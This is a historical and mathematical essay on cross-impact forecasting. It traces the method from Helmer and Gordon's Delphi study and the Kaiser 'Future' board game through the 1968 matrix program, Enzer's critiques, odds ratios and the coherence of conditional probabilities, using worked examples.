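# Olaf Helmer, Theodore Gordon and the development of cross-impact analysis

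## From Delphi forecasts to the "Future" board game

Cross-impact analysis is a method of forecasting in which people estimate how one future event would change the probability of others. A working nuclear rocket, for example, would make a landing on Mars more likely. Forecasters collect many such judgments and then use random numbers to see which combinations of events come up most often. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in the United States in 1966. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to the question of whether a forecast could be based on people's beliefs about how future events might interact. Gordon and Helmer first used the idea in "Future", a board game they designed for the Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical Corporation.

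Helmer (1910–2011) was a logician who earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1934 under the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He moved to the United States in 1937 and worked for a time as assistant to another philosopher, Rudolf Carnap. From 1946 to 1968 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, where his interests drifted from logic toward prediction.

Gordon came to the subject from the aerospace industry. *The Year 2000* (Haydon, 1967), a lecture by an assistant to RAND's president, places him at Douglas Aircraft. He was also a consultant to RAND. In 1968 he and Helmer helped found the Institute for the Future, a nonprofit forecasting organization.

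### The 1964 Delphi study

Their collaboration began with Delphi, a survey method in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. Keeping the experts apart stops a persuasive or famous colleague from swaying the others. According to Haydon, Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey had suggested polling panels of experts about the future about twenty years earlier, but few people took notice.

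Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe a large-scale Delphi trial. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Nearly half were RAND staff; the outsiders included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart.

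The science panel began by naming inventions that its members thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items and asked each expert to distribute a probability for each item over a series of time periods. They then calculated the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of occurring. They reported the areas of agreement to the panel, asked dissenters for their reasons, and shared those reasons in the last round.

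For example, the median forecast for the popular use of drugs to control personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer also reworded the item between rounds, and they could only guess how much of the narrowing came from the clearer question. Across all the repeated questions, the final spread was typically about five-eighths of the original.

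They then combined the panels' answers into descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. The 1984 description included a permanent base on the Moon, crewed flights past Mars and Venus, automatic translating machines and routine organ transplants. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts many of the study's predictions as having come true, including artificial organs, but no Moon base had been built by 1984.

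The problem with such a picture lies more in how the forecasts combine than in any single forecast. Suppose ten events each have an even chance of happening by 1984. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 1 in 1,024. That chance is much higher if the events make one another more likely, and lower if some make others less likely. A table of median dates cannot distinguish these cases, because the experts dated each event separately.

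Gordon and Helmer did not list the interdependence of events among the weaknesses of their study. Their critique has seven headings, including panel turnover, ambiguous questions, uneven expertise and too much averaging of opinions. Another heading, the self-fulfilling prophecy, covers how announcing a forecast can change the probability of the event, but not how one event can change the probability of another. If f(x) is the chance of an event once someone has announced a forecast of x, the forecast is consistent when f(x) = x.

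Gordon and Helmer came closer to the idea elsewhere in the study. The population panel expected growth to level off without famine. Other panels expected commercial synthetic food within forty years, but a fair worldwide system for distributing food only much later. Comparing these forecasts, Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the population panel would have stayed as optimistic after another round or two of questions. They also asked the war panel to estimate the chance of a major war again, supposing that governments vigorously pursued the measures each expert favored. The typical respondent lowered his estimate of the chance of war within ten years by a quarter.

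The weapons panel estimated two dates for each new system, one assuming business as usual and one assuming a crash program. For more than half of the systems, the crash program cut the expected wait by at least half. Gordon and Helmer then asked for a single date, so each expert had to guess whether a crash program would happen. Because the answers now also reflected doubts about that condition, their precision, measured by how tightly they clustered, was a median of 30 percent lower than for the business-as-usual dates. The paired dates were in effect conditional forecasts, though the condition was always a policy and never another event on the list.

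In March 1967, Haydon made this point in a public RAND lecture in Detroit, saying that straight-line projections mislead and that "we must look for interactions between competing futures".

### Events, probabilities and dice

To work with interactions, a forecaster needs stricter terms than the Delphi panels used. An event is a possible development, worded so that it either has or has not happened by a set date, such as "household robots are on sale by 1990" rather than "progress in robotics." Gordon and Helmer admitted that in 1964 they had sometimes asked for the date of something that could only happen gradually. An event's initial probability is the one it is given before any cross-impacts are calculated.

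A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has an initial probability of 0.50, and the experts judge that this would rise to 0.75 if another event occurred. The cross-impact is the change in probability, here an increase of 0.25.

A scenario is one combination of events that happen and events that do not. The sixty events in the Kaiser game allow 2⁶⁰ scenarios, more than a billion billion, which is too many for anyone to write out and weigh. The practical alternative is the Monte Carlo method, which means repeating a calculation many times with random numbers and counting how often each result appears.

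Helmer's circle was using dice, or something very like them, to generate random numbers in the fall of 1966. Helmer-Hirschberg (1966), in *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (the longer surname is also Helmer's), describes a workshop that simulated social planning at a University of Pittsburgh conference that September. Jones (2021), in *Buckminster Fuller, Isaac Asimov & Other Futurists Make Predictions*, describes a 1967 CBS television film that opens with a panel of experts at the same university rolling twenty-sided dice. The panel had given each development on a list a probability from zero to 100 percent, and the rolls determined which ones came about. The resulting world had household robots, hundred-year lives and "opinion control". The place, date and dice make it likely that the film shows Helmer's workshop, although Jones does not name him.

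Walter Cronkite, who presented the film, explained the dice as a Monte Carlo technique. In his explanation, whether each development occurred depended only on its own roll, but the Kaiser game had a further step.

### How the game worked

The best inventory of the game is the Computer History Museum's *Future, a game of strategy, influence and chance*, a catalog record of one surviving box. The museum credits Helmer, Gordon and Dr. Hans Goldschmidt as the designers. The box holds sixty event cards, news cards lettered A to J, a survey card, a twenty-sided die, four game boards with a center cross, ten score sheets, an eight-page instruction booklet and twenty-five playing pieces in each of four colors. The play money comes in bills of one billion and five billion "future dollars", so players evidently spent on the scale of governments.

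Each event card described one future event. Gordon recalls that the initial probabilities came largely from his and Helmer's judgment. A player rolled the die to decide whether the event occurred. If it did, the player turned the card over and read the cross-impacts on the back, which might raise the probability of event 12 by 10 percent and lower that of event 53 by 15 percent. The card gave brief reasons for these links, and the players kept track of the changing probabilities. At the end they had one stack of cards for events that had happened and another for events that had not, which together made up the scenario.

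In an invented example of a turn, one card reads "nuclear rocket engine in service", with a probability of 40 percent, and another reads "astronauts land on Mars", with 20 percent. The back of the engine card adds 40 percentage points to the probability of a landing. The faces of the die in this example run from 5 to 100 in steps of five, and an event occurs when the roll is no higher than its probability.

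The engine card comes up first, and the player rolls 35. The engine enters service, the player turns the card over, and the probability of a Mars landing rises from 20 to 60 percent. The player then rolls 55 for the landing, so astronauts reach Mars. If the engine roll had been 45, the probability of a landing would have stayed at 20 percent, and the same roll of 55 would have meant no landing.

Players could also pay to make a favored event more likely, which Gordon compares to investing in research and development. He adds that it might be best to spend the money on a secondary event with a helpful cross-impact on the one the player wanted. This depends on prices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a billion dollars could add either 5 points to the probability of the Mars landing, which is hard to speed up, or 30 points to the probability of the engine.

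| | No investment | A billion on the landing | A billion on the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the engine | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of the landing if the engine occurs | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Chance of the landing if it does not | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Overall chance of the landing | 36% | 41% | 48% |

The last row is the average of the two chances of a landing, weighted by the chance of each engine outcome. With no investment, this is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. Investing in the engine raises the chance of a Mars landing by 12 percentage points, while investing in the landing itself raises it by 5.

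The advantage disappears if a billion dollars raises the probability of either event by the same amount. Five extra points on the engine add only 5 × 0.4 = 2 points to the landing, so a player whose only goal is the landing should invest in it directly. Investing in the earlier event is better when that event is cheaper to influence or helps several wanted events at once, and looking for such events is the part of the game most like planning. If the engine also added 40 points each to a lunar colony and a flight to Jupiter, 5 extra points on the engine would add 2 points to each of the three goals, or 6 in all.

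A single play of "Future" ends with astronauts either on Mars or not, so the landing's 36 percent chance becomes apparent only over many plays. Most people would not play that many times with a die and sixty cards. In 1968, Gordon and a colleague, H. Hayward, used a computer to do the repetition.

Nearly thirty years later, Gordon wrote that an event occurred if the number on the die was equal to or greater than the event's probability, but this is almost certainly a slip. Under that rule, likely events would occur less often than unlikely ones. On a die marked from 5 to 100, an event with a probability of 80 percent would occur on only five faces out of twenty, or 25 percent of the time, while an event with a probability of 20 percent would occur on seventeen faces, or 85 percent of the time. Renumbering the faces would not fix this, because a roll is never more likely to reach a high number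 than a low one. Later in the same text, Gordon correctly describes the computer procedure, in which an event occurs if the random number is less than its probability.

### Release and reception in 1966

Kaiser gave the game away as a promotional gift instead of selling it. Gordon says that the company produced many thousands of copies for its 100th anniversary. The gifts are well documented, but the anniversary cannot be right, because the industrialist Henry J. Kaiser only started making aluminum in the 1940s. A twentieth anniversary would fit better.

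Sources also disagree about the date. The historian Jenny Andersson (2018) writes in *The Future of the World*, whose cover shows Gordon's own copy of the game, that the three designers invented it in 1969. The Computer History Museum dates its copy to 1966. The box contains a New York Times article of October 22, 1966, and a letter from Helmer to Paul Armer, whose family donated the game. The diary of the game designer Sid Sackson (1966) confirms the earlier date. On the day the article appeared, Sackson noted that a friend had told him about the game. He wrote that it was called "Future", that it was not for distribution to the general public, and that New York's mayor, John Lindsay, would be getting a copy.

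Sackson bought the paper, filed the article and thought of writing to Lindsay about the game. His entry for October 24, 1966, records that he telephoned Kaiser instead, and that a man in public relations suggested he write in but was not very encouraging. "Future" eventually reached players beyond Kaiser's gift list. Gordon recalls that it was used in many classrooms in the 1970s, reworked to deal with problems such as urban crises.

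## The 1968 computer version of the matrix

Gordon and Hayward programmed the Kaiser game at the University of California, Los Angeles, and published the method in the journal *Futures* in December 1968 as *Initial Experiments with the Cross-Impact Matrix Method of Forecasting*. Gordon recalls that the first programs played almost exactly like the game. The main addition was a formula, which the computer used to calculate each change in probability from a few judgments about each pair of events instead of reading it off a card. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision Aid* (Schindler, 1979), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains the calculation step by step.

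### Filling in the matrix

Gordon and Hayward drew their events from the literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions. They gave each event an initial probability and a date. They then arranged the events in a cross-impact matrix, a table with the acting events in the rows and the affected events in the columns. For each cell, they supposed that the row event was certain to occur and judged how this would affect the column event.

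The judgment had three parts. The mode was whether the impact made the other event more likely (enhancing) or less likely (inhibiting), the strength was the size of the impact, and the time lag was how long it took to be felt. According to Schindler, a single number from −1 to +1 recorded both mode and strength. Gordon remembers a scale from −10 to +10, which is presumably the same scale multiplied by ten.

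Here is a small invented matrix about transport, in which a plus sign means an enhancing impact:

| If this event occurs | Initial probability | Impact on tunneling | Impact on trains | Impact on car ban | Impact on air travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tunneling | 0.40 | – | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fast underground trains | 0.50 | 0 | – | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Cars banned from city centers | 0.30 | +0.3 | +0.4 | – | 0 |
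| Cheap short-haul air travel | 0.60 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 | – |

A matrix of n events needs n² − n judgments, so 4 events need 12, 40 need 1,560, and the 60 in the Kaiser game would need 3,540. Gordon notes that most later studies used between 10 and 40 events.

Gordon and Hayward also put an extra digit in each cell for the order of the two events. The digit was 2 if the row event was a necessary predecessor of the column event, 1 if it was a likely predecessor, and 0 if the order did not matter.

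### The quadratic formula

Let P be the probability of an event before another event, m, occurs, and let P′ be its probability afterward. Gordon and Hayward assumed that the two were related by a quadratic equation:

P′ = aP² + bP + c

They then fixed the coefficients with three conditions. An impossible event had to stay impossible, so P = 0 must give P′ = 0, which makes c zero. A certain event had to stay certain, so P = 1 must give P′ = 1. That makes a + b equal to 1, and the equation becomes:

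P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P

The last condition concerns time. If m occurs only at the very end of the forecast period, its influence has no time to work, so P′ must equal P and a must be zero. Gordon and Hayward assumed that a shrinks in a straight line toward that point:

a = kS(t − t_m)/t

Here t is the length of the forecast period, t_m is the time from the start of the period until m occurs, and S is the strength, between 0 and 1. The mode k is either +1 or −1.

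Rearranging the equation gives the change in probability, P′ − P = −aP(1 − P). Since P(1 − P) is never negative, the probability rises only if a is negative. So k must be −1 for an enhancing impact and +1 for an inhibiting one. Schindler reverses the signs of a, which would make enhancing impacts lower the probability. The mistake is easy to make if a plus sign in the matrix means "enhancing".

In the transport example, suppose the forecast covers twenty years and cheap tunneling arrives after ten. Its impact on underground trains has a strength of 0.8 and half the period is left, so a = −1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The probability of the trains rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.60. If the trains had started at 0.10, the same impact would have raised them only to 0.136. The table gives the results for three starting probabilities, along with the most the formula allows, which results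 from an impact of strength 1 by an event at the start of the period.

| Starting probability | Enhancing, strength 0.8, half the period left | Inhibiting, strength 0.8, half the period left | Strongest possible enhancing impact | Strongest possible inhibiting impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.936 | 0.864 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

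An enhancing impact can raise an event's probability from P to at most 2P − P², the chance of at least one success in two independent tries. An inhibiting impact can lower it to no less than P², the chance that both tries succeed.

The 1968 formula allows much smaller changes in probability than the game did. In the earlier example of the nuclear rocket engine, the card raised the chance of a Mars landing from 20 to 60 percent. Under the formula, no single event could raise it above 36 percent.

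The formula also treats time crudely. It accounts for the time lag only by scaling each impact to the share of the forecast period that remains, so every impact builds up at the same steady rate. A law that bans cars from city centers might change travel within weeks, but if it passed in the nineteenth year of a twenty-year forecast, the formula would give its impact only a twentieth of its full strength.

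### A thousand plays

The computer picked an event and used a random number, in place of the die, to decide whether it occurred. If the event occurred, the program applied the formula to the events still undecided. If it did not, their probabilities stayed the same. The program repeated this until it had decided every event, which completed one play, a single pass through the matrix that produces one scenario. Gordon recalls that the program took the events in random order, though Schindler adds that necessary predecessors came first.

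Gordon and Hayward ran 1,000 plays. The share of plays in which an event occurred became its final probability.

If the example had only tunneling and trains, and tunneling were always decided first, tunneling would occur in about 400 of the 1,000 plays. In those plays the trains would have a 60 percent chance and would occur about 240 times. In the other 600 plays they would keep their 50 percent chance and occur about 300 times. The total would be about 540, so the final probability of the trains would be 0.54, up 4 percentage points from the initial 0.50.

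The count varies by chance. With 1,000 plays and a probability near one half, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a shift of 1 or 2 points can't be distinguished from chance. More plays would narrow the margin but would not improve the judgments in the matrix.

The program's handling of necessary predecessors looks flawed. Suppose underground trains were impossible without cheap tunneling. The program would process tunneling first, but if tunneling failed, the trains would keep their 50 percent chance, and Schindler describes no other rule to prevent this. Setting their initial probability to zero would not help, because the formula would leave it at zero even if tunneling succeeded.

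### The Minuteman and transport trials

Gordon and Hayward tried the method on a historical problem, the American decision to deploy Minuteman, a nuclear missile launched from underground silos. They also used it to study how transport might develop in the future as technology advanced and social attitudes changed. In both trials the experimenters supplied all the estimates themselves.

Hindsight matters most in the Minuteman example. When Gordon and Hayward chose the events and judged the links between them, they knew that the United States had deployed the missile in 1962. A matrix built with hindsight can show that the calculation gives sensible results, but it is weak evidence that the method could have forecast the decision to deploy the missile.

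One of the four ways they analyzed the output was to rank the events by final probability and read the top of the list as a scenario. They found the result plausible but recognized that it was no more consistent than other scenarios the matrix could produce. Two rival technologies can both rank high even if few plays contain both. The computer could also preserve the actual combinations by recording each play as a string, with a one for each event that occurred and a zero for each that did not.

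Gordon and Hayward also ranked events by the shift between initial and final probability, to find those that the rest of the list influenced most. In the transport trial, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other mode of travel. They then used the matrix to trace the causes of such shifts, and suggested that changing customer preferences, social customs and technical innovations might favor the trains. Schindler criticized this as "an elaborate way to state the probability shift conclusion".

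The ranking by shift has another weakness. Under the formula, events that start near 0.50 move most easily, so an event can top the list because of its initial probability rather than because it has many strong links. A large gain also does not imply a high final probability. The transport result therefore shows that the links in the matrix raised the estimated probability of underground trains, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would build them.

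The remaining analysis was a policy test. Gordon and Hayward treated a policy as a decision to spend resources on making certain events more likely, much as players did in the game. To test a policy, they raised the initial probabilities of those events by an arbitrary amount, ran the matrix again and looked at how the scenarios changed. In the two-event example, a program that raised the chance of cheap tunneling from 0.40 to 0.70 would raise the final probability of the trains from 0.54 to 0.57. With only 1,000 plays in each run, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Schindler credits a critic named Johnson with the objection that even a difference too large to be due to chance may not matter to a policymaker.

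### Admitted weaknesses and Enzer's objections

Gordon and Hayward presented their method as provisional. They chose the quadratic because it was convenient and intuitively appealing, and encouraged others to try different forms. They saw little justification for treating the effects of mode, strength and time as linear, and thought a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, would suit better. They called it an oversimplification to assume that non-occurrence had no effect, but said this would be easy to fix. They also recommended that future studies collect estimates with a method such as Delphi instead of relying on the experimenters.

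Selwyn Enzer, a researcher at the Institute for the Future, raised several of these points. He objected that the quadratic arbitrarily limits how far a probability can move. The largest shifts always occur at P = 0.50, and unlikely events can never gain much, though they are often the ones a forecaster most wants to examine. A breakthrough in materials might turn a remote possibility into a likely one, but the formula can at most double its probability. The formula also restricts how far the probability of a likely event can fall. A new treaty might stop a weapons program that had seemed 90 percent certain, but the formula cannot lower that probability below 81 percent. Enzer granted that the quadratic prevents impossible results, such as a negative probability.

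He also argued that ignoring non-occurrence makes the initial probabilities ambiguous. Gordon explains that in the first applications each initial probability assumed that the other events had not occurred. The trains' 0.50 therefore already meant "without cheap tunneling", and the program was right to leave it unchanged when tunneling failed. But people estimating the chance of underground trains will often have already allowed for the chance of cheap tunneling. Their 0.50 is the overall probability, so the program counts the benefit of tunneling twice when it raises the figure to 0.54. To keep the overall probability at 0.50, the program would have to lower the figure to about 0.43 whenever tunneling failed. Enzer accepted that people may find it hard to estimate the effect of an event not happening.

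Another complaint was that Gordon and Hayward had not defined the cross-impact factors adequately. It is hard to know what an expert means by a strength of 0.8. In the worked example, a strength of 0.8 added 10 percentage points to one probability and fewer than 4 to another, and an expert who chose that value might have intended neither change.

### Enzer's Delphi version

Enzer's first remedy was to change the source of the estimates. In *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques*, a working paper for the Institute for the Future, Enzer (1970) combined the matrix with a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts chose the events and estimated the probabilities and impacts. He kept the quadratic formula and still assumed that an event's non-occurrence had no effect on the others, so his own objections to both applied here too.

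The panel let Enzer measure disagreement. For each impact, he kept the spread of opinion, such as the range covering the middle half of the answers. Wide spreads along a row meant that the experts were unsure how that row's event would affect the others, and wide spreads down a column meant that they were unsure how the others would affect that column's event. Gordon and Hayward had no comparable measure because they made all their estimates themselves.

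Enzer also found a way to learn something from the matrix before running any plays. To find the dominant events, those with the most influence overall, he added up each row and ignored the minus signs. To find the sensitive events, those that respond most to the others, he added up each column and kept the signs. The invented transport matrix gives these totals:

| Event | Dominance (row total, signs ignored) | Sensitivity (column total, signs kept) |
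|---|---|---|
| Cheap tunneling | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Fast underground trains | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Cars banned from city centers | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Cheap short-haul air travel | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Tunneling is the dominant event and air travel the most sensitive, but the second result is misleading. The impacts on trains are much larger, at +0.8, +0.4 and −0.6, and partly cancel when added. An event with large positive and negative impacts can therefore look insensitive, even though its prospects depend heavily on which other events occur. The row totals do not account for how likely an event is. An event with a 2 percent chance of occurring could rank as dominant, yet it would influence very few plays.

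Enzer also asked the panel to rate the importance of each event, and combined the ratings with these totals to suggest where to act. An important event that responds little to the others needs direct intervention, whereas a sensitive one might be easier to influence through the events that affect it. Where the experts disagreed widely about an impact, he advised studying it further before deciding.

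## Conditional probabilities, consistency and the order of events

The ambiguity that Enzer found in initial probabilities disappears if every expert follows the same convention. Gordon describes two conventions. In the original one, experts judge each event as if none of the others had occurred. In the newer one, which he calls more elegant, they give each event an overall probability that takes the chances of the other events into account.

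If the experts judged each event in isolation, the final probabilities are new forecasts that replace their figures. If they gave overall probabilities that already account for the other events, the program should return roughly the same numbers, and the matrix is mainly useful for testing policies and checking whether the judgments are consistent.

### Limits on a conditional probability

The overall probabilities of two events limit their conditional probabilities. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60. Those add up to 110, so at least 10 futures must contain both events, and at most 50 can. The probability of n given m is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 0.17 and 0.83. An expert who thinks that m would make n impossible has to change at least one of the two overall probabilities.

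The general rule comes from splitting the probability of event 1 into two parts, according to whether event 2 occurs:

P(1) = P(2) × P(1|2) + P(not 2) × P(1|not 2)

Here P(1|2) means the probability of event 1 given that event 2 occurs. The unknown P(1|not 2) must be between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the limits:

[P(1) + P(2) − 1] / P(2) ≤ P(1|2) ≤ P(1) / P(2)

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. Gordon's equation 4, which gives the lower limit on its own, has a misprinted sign that means "at most" where it should mean "at least". The next equation, which combines the two limits, has the right signs.

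When a judgment falls outside the limits, Gordon leaves the correction to the participants. They may decide that they had not fully allowed for m when they estimated n, or that their conditional probability was too low. He considers this kind of learning one of the main benefits of the method.

The limits rule out only some mistaken estimates. If two events each have a probability of 0.10, the limits are 0 and 1, so any estimate of the conditional probability is allowed. The limits also apply only to overall probabilities. If 0.50 is the probability of n when m does not occur, then m could make n impossible without contradiction. Since the probability that m does not occur is 0.4, the overall probability of n would then be 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20.

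### The odds-ratio procedure

By 1994, according to Gordon, programs normally used odds ratios instead of the quadratic formula of 1968. An event's odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the factor by which another event multiplies them. In Gordon's four-event example, event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.50, so the odds ratio is 4.5.

Here is his whole matrix, with the odds ratios in parentheses:

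| If this event occurs | Initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes | Event 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 (1.5) | 0.85 (1.9) | 0.40 (0.67) |
| Event 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 (4.5) | – | 0.60 (0.5) | 0.55 (1.2) |
| Event 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.50 (1.5) | – | 0.60 (1.5) |
| Event 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 (1.0) | 0.70 (3.5) | 0.55 (0.41) | – |

An odds ratio of 4.5 would raise a probability of 0.05 to 0.19, nearly four times as high, which answers Enzer's objection that unlikely events could never gain much. The same ratio would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.82, and the result stays below 1 however large the ratio is.

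The procedure also adjusts an event's probability when another event does not occur. The program calculates this effect, which the experts do not estimate, from the equation that splits P(1) into two parts. For events 1 and 2, this is 0.25 = 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × P(1|not 2), so P(1|not 2) is only 0.017. The corresponding odds ratio is about 0.05. An expert who chose 0.60 for P(1|2) may not have realized that this made event 1 almost impossible if event 2 did not occur.

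One play of the matrix might go as follows, with invented random numbers:

1. The program picks event 2 and draws 0.31. This is less than 0.40, so event 2 occurs. The probabilities of events 1, 3 and 4 become 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55.
2. It picks event 3 and draws 0.72, so event 3 does not occur. The non-occurrence odds ratios are 3.67 for event 1 and 0.25 for event 4. Event 1 rises to 0.85 and event 4 falls to 0.23.
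3. It picks event 4 and draws 0.40, so event 4 does not occur. This has no effect on event 1, because its odds ratio is 1.
4. It draws 0.50 for event 1, which occurs. The scenario is that events 1 and 2 happen and events 3 and 4 do not.

The program then starts the next play from the initial probabilities. In step 2, the example multiplies the current odds of event 1, which already include the effect of event 2, whereas Gordon's formula multiplies the initial odds. Taken literally, the formula would give event 1 a probability of 0.55 after step 2 and erase the effect of event 2, which he is very unlikely to have intended.

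### Two answers for the same pair

All twelve conditional probabilities in Gordon's matrix are within the limits, but they cannot all be correct as ordinary conditional probabilities. There are two ways to calculate the chance that events 1 and 2 both happen, and by the product rule of probability they must agree:

- P(2) × P(1|2) = 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24
- P(1) × P(2|1) = 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125

The other five pairs fail the same test. In three of the six pairs, the two effects even run in opposite directions. Event 1 makes event 3 more likely, for example, while event 3 makes event 1 less likely. This is impossible with ordinary conditional probabilities, because if event 3 is more common than usual in futures with event 1, then event 1 must also be more common than usual in futures with event 3.

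New initial probabilities would not solve the problem. Applying the product rule to events 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and multiplying the results, cancels the initial probabilities and leaves a condition on the conditional ones:

P(1|2) × P(2|3) × P(3|1) = P(2|1) × P(3|2) × P(1|3)

In Gordon's matrix the left side is 0.255 and the right side is 0.045, so at least one of the six conditional probabilities has to change.

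Running the program may not reveal the conflict either. Gordon suggests that when experts give overall probabilities, differences between the initial and final figures can indicate inconsistent judgments. But if the matrix contained only events 1 and 2, their final probabilities would match the initial 0.25 and 0.40, apart from chance variation, because the program sets the non-occurrence effects to make them match. The two events would occur together in about 18 percent of plays, the average of 24 and 12.5 percent.

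One explanation is that the judgments are incoherent, in which case the experts should revise them. If 0.60 is right for event 1 given event 2, then the probability of event 2 given event 1 must be 0.96, not 0.50. If the experts are sure of the 0.50, then they must lower the 0.60 to 0.31.

The other explanation is that the numbers describe causal effects in time, which need not be symmetric. In the earlier example of the nuclear rocket engine, news of a Mars landing would be good evidence that the engine was in service, and would raise the probability of that from 0.40 to 0.67. But a landing made without the engine might not make its later development any more likely. Gordon's question to the experts, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?", could be read as asking about either evidence or causal effect.

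The causal reading makes better sense of Gordon's second example, from the chemical industry. Declining returns on conventional research raise the chance that chemists will do much of their research on computers from 0.25 to 0.50, while computer research lowers the chance of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05. These figures are inconsistent as ordinary conditional probabilities, because they put the chance of both events at 0.10 by one calculation and 0.0125 by the other. But they make sense as causal effects, since poor results lead companies to use computers, which then improve the results.

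However, the equation behind the limits and the non-occurrence effects holds for ordinary conditional probabilities. If the experts are estimating causal effects, the program can't use that equation to work out what happens when an event fails to occur. Analysts have to ask the experts for those estimates, as in the later SMIC method.

### Coherence or causation

In 1972 Dalkey, Helmer's former RAND colleague, published a version of the method that used conditional probabilities in the matrix. Linstone and Turoff included his paper in *The Delphi Method* (1975). In the paper, he discusses consistent systems of probabilities and how to resolve inconsistencies, then turns to scenarios.

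In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) also set out requirements for a set of probabilities to be admissible and expressed misgivings about practice at the time.

Two other critics, Mitchell and Tydeman, objected that Gordon and Hayward's procedure had "no mechanism to ensure that basic pairwise probability relationships remained intact" (quoted by Schindler). The transport matrix in the previous section shows the problem. Cheap tunneling raises the probability of underground trains from 0.50 to 0.60, so the chance of both is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. But the trains have no impact on tunneling, so calculating the same chance from the trains gives 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. The 1968 program would not detect the difference. Mitchell and Tydeman developed an alternative called cross-event analysis. Schindler compared methods partly by how each one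 obtained consistent estimates, and he chose theirs for his own trial on an imaginary crisis in South Asia.

Murray Turoff, who published his method in the same year as Dalkey, took the opposite approach. Schindler describes it under the heading "assumed consistency", meaning that the analyst assumes the experts' judgments are already consistent. Turoff also built scenarios without random numbers, by treating events with a probability of at least 0.5 as happening and the rest as not happening.

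In Gordon's four-event matrix, Turoff's rule would give a scenario with only events 3 and 4. If event 2 were certain, the other three events would have probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, according to its row, so the scenario would include all four. The rule gives a planner one definite scenario, but it excludes an event with a probability of 0.49 and includes one at 0.50 as if it were as likely as one at 0.99.

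Helmer took the causal view. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (Helmer, 1977) describes the matrix as a set of estimates of the causal relationships among events, and refers to a paper on "causal cross-impact analysis" that he had published that February. He thought of the matrix as a substitute for a theory. A government that doubles the gasoline tax to save fuel can rely on the economic rule that higher prices reduce demand, and on past data for the size of the effect. A planner whose problem spans technology, population and changing values has no such rules, and Helmer considered a cross-impact matrix "better-than-nothing" in that case.

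Helmer admitted that a number in a cell is not an explanation by itself. In a Delphi survey, though, experts who claim that one event affects another have to justify the claim, and their reasons may provide an explanation. He also extended the method to trends (quantities followed over time, such as population) by treating a trend's departure from its expected value as an event.

Helmer had some evidence that experts' initial probabilities were worth using. A survey at the Institute for the Future had found that about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent chance of happening by the time of the survey had happened. He cites no similar check of the cross-impacts. Causal estimates are harder to check because nobody can observe how the same period would have gone without the event.

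### Random order in a policy test

The order of events matters even if the experts agree on every number. Gordon's chemical-industry example has five events: a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics, more government intervention in innovation, chemical research on computers, the industry's expansion into textiles, and declining returns on conventional research. When he set the probability of computer research to 1 and ran the matrix again, the probability of declining returns fell from 0.20 to 0.13. Yet the experts had put the probability of declining returns, given computer research, at 0.05.

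Gordon doesn't comment on the gap, and the following calculation is not his. The program decides the events in random order, so in about half the plays it decides declining returns before computer research. In those plays computer research can't affect declining returns, whose probability is still about 0.20. In the other half the probability is about 0.05. The average is 0.125, close to Gordon's 0.13.

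The same average also accounts for his other results, including those from a second test in which he made government intervention certain:

| Event made certain | Affected event | Initial probability | Conditional probability | Average of the two | Gordon's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer research | Plastics | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Computer research | Government intervention | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
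| Computer research | Textiles | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Computer research | Declining returns | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Government intervention | Plastics | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Government intervention | Computer research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Government intervention | Textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| Government intervention | Declining returns | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

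All eight averages are within 0.01 of Gordon's figures. The remaining differences could come from rounding, chance or the effects of the other events.

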